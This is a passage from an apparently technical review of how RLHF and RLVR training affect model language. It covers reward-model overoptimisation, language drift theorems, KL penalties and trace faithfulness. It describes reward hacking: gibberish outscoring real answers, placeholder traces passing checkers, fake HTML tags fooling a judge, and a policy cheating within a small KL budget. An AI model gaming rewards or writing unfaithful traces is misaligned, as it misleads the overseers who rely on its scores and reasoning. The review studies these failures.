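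Some narrowing would occur even if a reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among texts that share the highest score. They credit the penalty with preserving the model's fluency and diversity. On their account, most of the anchoring in RLHF comes from the penalty and little from the preference model.

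Çağatan and Akgün (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They used a learned preference reward to train policies to summarise Reddit posts, but replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread its probability more widely. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with the reference summaries.

| Policy | Training | Result |
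|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | KL penalty, well tuned | Won about 50–55% of comparisons |
| 1 billion parameters | No KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimised at every entropy setting |
| 1 billion parameters | No KL penalty or entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁷ | Won about 50% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |
| 2.8 billion parameters | No KL penalty, learning rates 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Never beat the SFT model |

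The 1-billion-parameter SFT model won 30 to 35 per cent of its comparisons, so the preference reward could improve a policy without a penalty if training was slow enough. But the reward did not keep the policy close to the reference model. In the smaller model's runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew almost linearly. The larger model's divergence ended at nearly the same value, but that model collapsed, even with a learning rate one-twentieth of the one that worked with the penalty.

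The test is imperfect because an entropy bonus rewards less predictable text and may itself have caused some of the damage. The win rate also gives little information about whether a bad summary was unreadable or just poor. Still, if preference scores alone were a strong anchor to human-like text, removing the KL penalty should have done less damage.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that scores highly under two open reward models, one of which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They ran two versions of the search against each model and compared the gibberish's scores with those of GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

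| Text | Mean score, Llama-based reward model | Mean score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Nonsense from the first search | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Nonsense from the second search | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The winning texts were mostly repeated strings, bits of code and fragments of several languages. With the Llama-based model, all 800 responses from the second search scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. If these are Bradley–Terry scores, even the first search's average lead of 16 points would imply odds of about ten million to one that a rater prefers the gibberish.

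The random tokens scored far below sensible answers, so these reward models do give most strange text low scores, as the second claim in the anchor hypothesis says. A policy that explored at random would almost always score low, but a few high-scoring exceptions can be enough for reinforcement learning to exploit. In the second search against the Llama-based model, the nonsense began with an average score of −18.15, and training raised that average by more than 60 points.

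An ordinary policy might never find such texts. The search started from nonsense and had no KL penalty, while an ordinary policy starts from fluent prose and would probably have to pass through many low-scoring texts to reach them. In the first search's results, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average, and only the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30, so a policy with shorter responses would have found little to exploit there. The preference model's low scores for most nonsense may therefore keep a policy close to fluent text, but they offer no protection once a policy reaches the high-scoring nonsense.

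### How the prose of tuned models differs from people's

Instruction-tuned models write differently from people, which we would not expect if preference training kept models close to human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment from *Do LLMs write like humans?*, in which six models each continued 500-word passages by human authors for another 500 words. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

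Sharpening could account for some of this, because it makes a phrase that is slightly too common in a base model's output much too common. Sharpening alone seems less likely to make a rare word a hundred times more common, because a rare word is seldom the most predictable choice. Raters may have liked vivid words, or the SFT examples may have contained many of them.

Other comparisons also find that model text is more uniform than human text and has its own peculiarities. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), people used a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than models did. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the models' text and 870 times in the large human collection. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that, compared with essays people wrote themselves, essays they wrote with language models had half as many pronouns, 14 per cent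 more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas people revising essays usually changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent.

The gap is smaller in scientific writing. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used a statistical model to distinguish human texts from versions that a language model had altered. Given one of each, the statistical model would correctly identify the human text about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Scientific prose may already be so impersonal that a language model has less to change.

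The size of a stylistic gap between human and model text depends on what it is measured against, because human writing also varies from person to person and from page to page. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the average difference between human and model text by the standard error of the differences between consecutive passages of human text. It also counts a model as failing if its continuations are much more uniform than people's, even when their average style is right.

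None of these figures isolates the effect of preference scores. Doing so would require measuring the same model before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after preference training. *Verbalized Sampling* provides limited evidence from simulated conversations in which one speaker asks the other to donate to charity. On a standard measure of vocabulary variety, human conversations scored 0.419, models given direct instructions averaged 0.178, and a small Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.400. Imitation may therefore preserve variety that general-purpose post-training removes, although these models also differ in size and purpose.

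### Mixed-language text

None of the works discussed here compares a preference model's scores for the same answer written in one language and in a mixture of two. In a simple test, researchers could replace some of the words in correct answers with accurate translations and measure how much the scores fell. They could also ask monolingual and bilingual raters to choose between the versions. Without such tests, the evidence that preference models discourage code-switching (moving between languages within a text) is indirect.

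Typicality bias alone would discourage mixing languages only slightly. Suppose a 200-token answer switches language three times, the base model gives each switch a probability of one in a thousand, and the words in between are as predictable as they would be in English. The switches lower the answer's log-probability by about 21 nats in total, or 0.1 nats per token. With α at 0.57, the score falls by 0.06, and raters would still choose the mixed answer 48.5 per cent of the time. A strong penalty would have to come from raters who could not follow the text.

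The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 contained fragments of many languages, so mixing languages does not guarantee a low score, although other patterns in the text may have mattered more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists "switching languages" among the signs that a policy has overoptimised its reward model, along with repeated text and too many special characters. The list is based on practical experience and gives no frequencies. But if overoptimised RLHF policies also switch languages, language switching alone is not enough to conclude that a checker caused it.

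## What an exact-answer checker leaves free

According to the third claim in the anchor hypothesis, a checker's verdict is as good on strange text as on ordinary text, and strangeness costs nothing. For a checker that tests only the final answer, this follows from the definition of the reward. If z is the reasoning trace and y the final answer,

r(x, z, y) = 1 if y is the correct answer to x, and 0 otherwise

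The condition doesn't depend on the trace z, so two responses with the same answer earn the same reward even if their traces read differently. Training still changes the traces, because reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of whole responses, including their traces.

### One group of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a harder question than the one about Mina's pens and gets four of them right. Three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones mix English and Chinese. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The last two columns show what happens if the developers subtract 1 from the reward of every mixed-language response.

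| Responses | Number | Checker reward | Advantage | Reward after penalty | Advantage after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, mixed | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, English only | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | +2 |
| Wrong, mixed | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong, English only | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the checker alone, the advantages of the mixed responses add up to 3 − 1 = +2, so training makes mixing more common, whereas with the penalty they add up to −2 and mixing becomes rarer. But the penalty also weakens the training signal for correct answers. It lowers the sum of the correct responses' advantages from +4 to +2, because three correct solutions now receive no more reward than a wrong answer in plain English.

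For any group of n responses, the summed push on mixing is

n q(1 − q)(a_mixed − a_plain) / s

where q is the share of responses that mix languages, a_mixed and a_plain are the shares of mixed and unmixed responses that are correct, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. A penalty of c on each mixed response changes the bracket to (a_mixed − a_plain − c). Here mixed responses are correct 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, so any penalty above 0.5 reverses the push.

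A style can therefore spread because it correlates with correct answers. The update is the same whether mixing languages helps or the policy just happens to mix them when it uses a good method that it learned from Chinese textbooks.

Style can also change by chance. If mixing were unrelated to correctness, and four of the eight responses were mixed and four correct, the push would be zero in about 51 per cent of groups, +2 or −2 in 46 per cent, and +4 or −4 in 3 per cent. Over thousands of groups these pushes mostly cancel, but seldom completely, so two runs with different random seeds can end up with different styles. The factor q(1 − q) is largest when both styles are common, so a style's frequency changes slowly when it is very high or very low.

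### Which format survives

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of selection in models whose entire training data they knew. They pretrained models from scratch on mathematical documents and up to three collections of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use computer code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 use prose. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with an answer checker as the only reward.

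Within one pass over the problems, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost exclusively in one format. This was usually the format in which it had been most accurate at the start, even if another was more common. One model began with 62 per cent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM format, then switched to TinyGSM. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the policy converged on that format instead, although TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell. A simple correlation between format and success can't explain that run, so chance or some more complicated interaction must have played a part.

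The same kind of checker that led small models towards code tended to lead models with 1 billion parameters towards English prose, probably because the larger models could solve more problems that way. Reinforcement learning also settled details that could not affect the answer. For example, a small model pretrained only on TinyGSM settled on one kind of quotation mark for the description at the top of each program, though Python accepts either.

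### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller wanted to know how far a trace can move under such a reward. In symbols, their measure of language drift for a policy π is

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( human(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

where the average runs over prompts that people write. They represent an RLVR run as any sequence of policies in which the expected reward never falls. An SFT run is any sequence in which the cross-entropy, the average of −ln π over responses from the SFT distribution, never rises. They also assume that human writers, the SFT distribution and every policy give each possible text at least some probability.

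Drift during RLVR has no upper limit (Theorem 1). The proof constructs a policy that samples from the starting policy with probability 1/(n + 1) and otherwise produces one fixed trace followed by the correct answer. Its expected reward is never below the starting policy's. Every other text becomes n + 1 times rarer, and drift increases by roughly ln(n + 1), which has no limit as n grows. At n = 999, every other text is a thousand times rarer and drift is about 6.9 nats higher.

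SFT does have an upper limit (Theorem 2). The SFT distribution gives every human text some probability, so a policy that almost stopped producing one of those texts would raise its cross-entropy. If the cross-entropy can't rise above its starting value, no human text can become arbitrarily rare. The limit may be enormous, however, because one of its factors is the largest ratio of a text's probability in human writing to its probability in the SFT distribution. A single trace that is a million times as likely in human writing as in the SFT distribution puts a factor of a million into the limit. The cross-entropy must also be measured on the distribution the SFT examples come from. If a model memorises a small set of examples, its cross-entropy on that distribution can rise while its training loss falls, and then the theorem doesn't apply.

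By Theorem 3, any cap on drift also limits expected reward, and some higher cap would allow more. A policy with the maximum reward would never give a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so its drift would be infinite. Blending a little of this policy into the best policy under the current cap raises the reward. No policy under the cap can earn more than the best one, so the blend must exceed the cap.

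### Checkers are not the dividing line

Theorem 1 separates reinforcement learning from SFT, but not checkers from preference models. If we replace the correct response in the proof with whichever text a preference model scores highest, the expected score never falls, every other text still becomes rarer, and drift still grows without limit. The same argument holds for any reward function.

The drift in the proof comes from what the policy stops writing. Sullivan and Koller fix the trace that people are least likely to write, but the proof would work just as well with a worked solution from a textbook. The single-text policy that Korbak and colleagues derived for a perfect preference reward without a KL penalty is infinitely far from human language by the same measure. A preference model might still strongly affect which text the policy keeps writing, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

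Models trained on preferences do drift in this sense. The cross-entropy of a model on human text equals the entropy of that text plus KL(human ‖ model). Training the model doesn't change the text's entropy, so any increase in cross-entropy is an equal increase in drift. Perplexity is e raised to the cross-entropy per token, so a rise from 10 to 15 means 0.41 more nats of drift per token. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF. On nine collections of text, including web pages, news stories and conversations with assistants, the RLHF versions consistently had higher perplexity, and further training on each collection did not close the gap. About a quarter of an RLHF model's responses to the same prompt shared an identical passage roughly a sentence long.

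*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in seven newer pairs of models and five collections of conversations. Human text was about as predictable as the model's own text for base models, but much less predictable for instruction-tuned models. Neither comparison separates RLHF from the SFT that usually comes before it, so we don't know how much the preference model contributed. But both rule out the idea that models trained with human preferences stay close to human writing in Sullivan and Koller's sense.

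### Does better reasoning require stranger text?

Sullivan and Koller conclude from Theorem 3 that frontier models trained with RLVR must drift further as they improve. They cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, which made traces more readable but reduced performance. The theorem gives much weaker grounds for concern because, as they acknowledge, the drift it requires can occur in the answers alone.

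Suppose people answer a question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are slips in the final line after a sound trace. A policy could write the same traces as people and correct the slips. Reducing its error rate from 5 per cent to one in a thousand would add 0.15 nats of drift, and reducing it to one in a million instead would add 0.49. Drift becomes infinite only if the policy never makes an error. Sullivan and Koller say they have not established how steeply reward rises with drift in practice, but in this example a policy can get almost all of the reward with very little drift.

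Their reply concerns tasks that people find hard, where most human traces lead to wrong answers. A policy that kept those traces but attached correct answers would have changed what the words mean, which would be real semantic drift. But the policy could instead write only the human traces that succeed. If people solve a problem one time in a hundred, a policy that imitated the successful solvers 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent would be about 2.2 nats from human language. As its accuracy approached 100 per cent, drift would grow without limit, even though each trace would be one that a person might have written.

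Korbak and colleagues give a construction of the same kind for a model that must never curse. It assigns zero probability to texts that contain curses and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged, so the remaining text does not degenerate. Problems harder than any a person has solved may have no successful human traces to imitate. But a new argument can be written in plain English, and the drift measure does not distinguish unfamiliar ideas from unfamiliar language.

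An experiment suggests that a model can drift less without losing accuracy. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with an ordinary checker. After each word, a coin flip determined whether the model in training or a frozen copy of the starting model would write the next one. The checker scored the joint answer, and GRPO updated the model only on the tokens it had written. The joint answer was more likely to be right when the frozen copy could continue the trace, so the checker indirectly rewarded traces that the copy could follow.

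| Training | Problems solved within four attempts, working alone | Surprise of the starting model at the trace (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.56% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at the tandem model's step | 53.14% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.001 | 55.24% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with KL penalty of 0.1 | 50.15% | 0.114 |
| Tandem | 54.85% | 0.118 |

The accuracy figures have standard errors of about two points, so the tandem model and the ordinary GRPO model performed about equally well. The tandem model's overall use of tokens was 37 per cent closer to the starting model's than the GRPO model's was. The GRPO model had begun using headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while the tandem model had begun using phrases that link one step to the next. The checker's score did not depend on either habit.

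Some of the tandem model's extra closeness to the starting model may reflect shorter training. Jiao and colleagues selected the tandem model at step 120 and the GRPO model at step 200. At step 120, the GRPO model's traces were slightly less surprising than the tandem model's, though it also solved fewer problems. The strong KL penalty reduced both drift and accuracy, which fits Sullivan and Koller's prediction. Whether limiting drift lowers accuracy seems to depend heavily on the method. All these distances are measured from the starting model, which had already been instruction-tuned, and not from human writing.

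### Drift on school arithmetic

To test whether RLVR produces more drift than SFT, Sullivan and Koller used both methods to train three base models on GSM8K. The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 (about 1 billion parameters each) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion). For each model and method, they searched for good settings, then ran the best configuration with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. SFT trained the models to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, while RLVR used a variant of GRPO.

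They measured drift indirectly, by how easily other models could follow a trace. They cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90 per cent of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then read the fragment, without the question, and guessed which answer the trace was leading to. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The legibility figures below summarise the difference between RLVR and SFT as the area under a curve across the cut-off points. A negative figure means that the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

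| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT | Same, at matched accuracy | Mutual legibility between seeds, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.56 |

In the last column, the readers are models from the other four seeds instead of the instruction-tuned models. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another's traces after RLVR than after SFT, so each run seems to have developed its own style, as we would expect if much of a trace's style is due to chance. The RLVR versions were also less accurate, so weaker readers could also explain the effect, but it persisted when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy (−0.15 and −0.14).

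Sullivan and Koller attribute Qwen's different result to the task being less new to it. Before training, Qwen's first answer was correct 41 per cent of the time, but it then went on to invent further questions, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. They estimate that about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could hardly solve the problems before training and had to learn something new. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, and that a model will do more of what it already does if that is enough to succeed.

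The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in size and training data as well as initial ability. The legibility score also depends partly on where in a trace the decisive calculation appears. The drift was mild, too. One Llama trace calls a $100 dog-grooming fee the "total cost of the dog", then correctly subtracts the discount to get $70. A reader would find this odd but could follow it. Sullivan and Koller say that none of their traces were as illegible as some from frontier models, and they did not test Theorem 3. Their experiment is good evidence that, on an unfamiliar task, training with a checker permits more drift than imitating worked solutions. They did not train with a preference model, so the experiment can't show whether one would have prevented the drift.

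### Higher accuracy, emptier traces

A trace can also lose its usefulness while remaining perfectly grammatical. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined two properties that people often take for granted in a reasoning trace. The first is whether the model uses it. They cut the trace off after k of its T tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it would have given after the whole trace. The causal importance of reasoning is then

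CIR = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between two coin flips with those probabilities. If the model has settled on its answer before the trace begins, p_k hardly changes and CIR is near zero. The second property, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), is whether the trace leads a reader to an answer by itself. The researchers removed any explicit statement of the answer, and GPT-4o mini then worked out an answer from the trace, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of traces for which the two answers agree.

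They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and symbol manipulation, and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On the tasks where both ended below 0.15, a second model trained to answer without a trace did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with a trace did 18 points better. So the tasks where traces became uninformative were mostly ones that didn't need a trace.

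A checker leaves the trace most free when the answer doesn't depend on it. No feature of the trace can then affect success, and only habits from earlier training can keep it meaningful. In a test with a Llama model, the trace for one number puzzle shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in the prompt, and still passed the checker. So did a Qwen trace for counting the 1s in a binary number, which began "antuor canoogle encoding and about, elsewhere as it were".

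When the answer does depend on the trace, a checker constrains the trace indirectly, because a trace that loses necessary information leads to wrong answers. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 tasks, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sullivan and Koller's models also used the content of their traces, since the probability of the original answer dropped sharply when the researchers replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question. But a trace only has to be useful to the model that wrote it, so its words can still have private meanings, like the "cost of the dog".

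A low SR score does not always mean bad writing. A trace that refers to "the grid" without copying out its numbers scores poorly because the reader can't see the question, but people often write that way. Training can still raise SR. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, using eight tasks where CIR and SR had been near zero. The final SR was about 0.65 with 64 traces and about 0.75 with 512, compared with less than 0.1 without any. Accuracy was also higher.

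Adding SR or CIR to the checker's reward also made traces more informative, with little or no loss of final accuracy. These traces contained more explicit calculations, but their vocabulary was less rich than after SFT. Rewarding a trace for being informative does not guarantee that it will resemble human writing, or vice versa.

### Which text the reward covers

The argument about the group of eight relied only on the checker's reward not depending on the trace. A preference model that scores only final answers also meets this condition. Its reward is r(x, y), so two responses with the same answer get the same score whatever their traces contain. If all eight answers had been in English, and the correct ones had scored higher than the wrong ones by a fixed amount, this preference model would have pushed language mixing up by the same +2.

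Conversely, a simple program can restrain a trace if the trace is part of its input. The penalty that reversed the push to −2 could come from a program that detects Chinese characters or from a preference model that scores mixed text lower. Either would work for this habit, but the program would miss every other kind of strangeness, while a preference model might catch some that its developers had not thought of.

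Early RLHF models such as InstructGPT wrote an answer with no separate reasoning trace, so the preference model scored everything the policy wrote. Reasoning models trained with checkers write long reasoning traces that the reward doesn't score. The move from RLHF to RLVR therefore tended to change both the source of the reward and how much of the text it covered. Separating their effects would take four kinds of training run, using either a preference model or a checker as the main reward, each with and without an added score for the trace.

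The trace and the answer share weights, so rewarding the answer may also change the trace. If it does, an answer-only preference model would probably affect the trace's style more than a checker would, because the preference model scores the wording of the whole answer, while a checker for Mina's change tests only for the number 8.

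## Other restraints on drift

RLHF and RLVR usually differ in more than the source of the reward and the text it covers. RLHF typically starts from a fine-tuned model, penalises KL divergence from it, and stops fairly soon. RLVR recipes often drop the penalty, sometimes start from a base model, and can run for thousands of steps. Any of these differences could cause drift that observers attribute to the checker.

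### The penalised objective and its optimum

With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β). If a checker awards 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the probability of each correct response relative to each wrong one rises by a factor of e^(1/β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses. If the reference model writes nine correct solutions in plain English for every correct one in mixed languages, the restricted model keeps that ratio. With a preference model, the optimum instead narrows towards the top-scoring text. In theory, then, a checker with a tiny KL penalty should preserve the reference model's style better than a preference model with the same penalty.

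Training may never reach the optimum, though, and a weak penalty barely limits how far the policy can move from the reference model during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the limit, assuming that the policy starts at the reference model and that no update lowers the penalised objective. If a share p₀ of the reference model's responses are correct, the average reward can rise by at most 1 − p₀, so the KL divergence can never exceed (1 − p₀)/β. The table applies both results to a problem that the reference model solves 20 per cent of the time.

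| β | Correct responses at the optimum | KL from the reference model at the optimum (nats) | Limit on KL during training (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.61 | 800 |

With β = 10, the policy learns almost nothing. With β = 0.001, it can learn to answer correctly every time, which requires moving only 1.61 nats, but the penalty limits movement only to 800 nats.

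The same β can also have different effects in different systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that RLHF implementations traditionally subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 when they are all 0 or 1. This at least doubles the weight of the reward without changing the penalty.

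### Why many RLVR recipes drop the penalty

Like the KL penalty, short training runs help keep a policy in the region where a reward model's scores are accurate. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run produced about four times the divergence.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that a rule-based checker removes this concern, so developers can set β to zero. This saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs and may improve results. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for RLVR, argues that the restriction isn't needed because models move far from their starting point anyway when they learn to write long reasoning traces. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) set β to zero because the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

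The Allen Institute for AI used a penalty of 0.1 during RLVR for the 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), but within a year it had dropped the penalty for the model's successor, Olmo 3, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *QwenGyre* (2026), a system for training agents on very long tasks, also disables the penalty, and *Euston* (2026) sets it to 0.001 to give the policy "substantial freedom". DeepSeek adjusts the penalty by subject and reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

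Some studies, however, have found the penalty useful. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without it, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. *PAIR* (2026), which trains agents with a learned reward, reports larger swings in reward at β = 0, steadier progress at 0.01, and visibly slower learning at 0.1 or more. NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no SFT. NVIDIA started from a policy that could already write coherent reasoning traces, and a β of 0.0001 helped keep training stable and outputs varied.

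As the policy in *Scaling Up RL* moved away from the reference model, however, the penalty began to dominate the loss and updates shrank. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, as DeepSeek also did for R1-Zero. Each replacement lets the policy move away again. In theory, the optimum after i rounds with penalty strength β is the same as after one round with strength β/i, so ten rounds at 0.0001 allow as much movement as one round at 0.00001.

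### How much the penalty helps

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty at various strengths by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size and tracking the gold score. At a given KL divergence, the penalty did not measurably change the gold score. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have done. It also raised the proxy score at each KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

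If this result holds generally, a penalty controls how far the policy drifts but has little effect on the direction. A short run without a penalty would then be about as well anchored as a longer run with one.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering the policy towards places where the reward is accurate, however far away they are. They suspect that a policy often exploits a reward model at sharp peaks, where a slight change in the text changes the score a great deal. If true quality changes smoothly, the scores around such a peak must be wrong. To avoid sharp peaks, they maximise

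J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average reward, ∇J its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ the strength of the regularisation. The second term is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply. To estimate its effect, they compute the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it, and compute the gradient again.

They compared this with a KL penalty and with no restraint, using three kinds of scorer. The first was a reward model trained on an AI model's preferences between answers to general requests. The other two scored answers to GSM8K problems. One was an ordinary checker, and the other was a language model that was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5.

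| Scorer and measure | Policy size (parameters) | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, win rate | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, win rate | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, win rate | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Checker, accuracy | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checker, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
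| Judge, accuracy | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped with both learned scorers but not with the checker, where it lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points. This supports the usual explanation for why RLVR recipes drop it. The reward-model results also go beyond what Gao and colleagues found. The penalty improved the win rate even though Ackermann and colleagues applied early stopping to all of their reward-model runs, which lasted 500 or 1,000 steps.

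The GSM8K results come close to testing the anchor hypothesis, because the runs without a restraint differ mainly in what grades correctness. The larger model's accuracy rose from 37.5 to 72.9 per cent with the checker but fell to 1.9 per cent with the judge. Policies trained against the judge without a restraint learned to add superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high grades for wrong answers, so the learned scorer drew the policy away from ordinary text. However, the judge was a small prompted model, not a preference model fitted to people's choices, and the experiment measured accuracy instead of readability.

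Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but it doesn't pull a policy back towards its starting model or human writing. It also can't correct a scorer that is wrong over a broad, flat region. If developers used it instead of the KL penalty, RLHF would lose its explicit anchor.

### Fluent text and changed conduct

A KL penalty probably does more to keep a model's sentences fluent than to keep its behavior from drifting. The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so text that is odd throughout receives a far larger penalty than one unusual decision followed by ordinary prose.

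With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.01 and a reward of 1 for success, going from certain failure to certain success offsets at most 100 nats of divergence from the reference model. A 500-token response in which each token is one nat less predictable than usual would add 500 nats, so the policy would score lower overall by writing it. But suppose the reference model cheats on a task one time in a thousand and then explains itself in normal English. A policy that always cheated this way would add only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At β = 0.001, the same reward offsets 1,000 nats, which is enough to allow even the odd text. The weak penalties in current RLVR recipes therefore do little to guarantee fluency or prevent cheating.

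Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a reward given to responses that agree with the majority of their group. Under a token-by-token penalty, changing the few tokens of the answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the long trace before them, so the answers can collapse to a single value while the reasoning stays much the same.

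RLVR also seems to concentrate its changes in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after RLVR and found that most of the change in next-token probabilities fell on a small share of tokens. Inserting a few of the trained model's token choices into the base model's responses was enough to recover the gain in performance, and inserting a few of the base model's choices into the trained model's responses erased it. The distinction between fluency and conduct does not always hold. In the judge experiments, the cheating consisted of strange text, and the KL penalty stopped much of it.

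### Learning from the model's own samples

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning restrains drift because it trains on responses sampled from the policy itself. It can reinforce a response only after sampling it, so a style that the policy almost never produces is unlikely to become common.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured the effect in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of versions, some with SFT and others with GRPO, using a reward for success and no KL penalty for the GRPO versions. They then used six unrelated benchmarks to measure what the models had forgotten. Scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the GRPO models learned the new task, while SFT models with similar gains on the new task had large losses on the benchmarks.

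Forgetting depended mostly on KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the fine-tuned one. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variance in forgetting among the language models. It explained 96 per cent in a smaller experiment, where a simple network learned to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. There, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labelling was closest to the starting network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so distance from the starting model mattered more than the algorithm.

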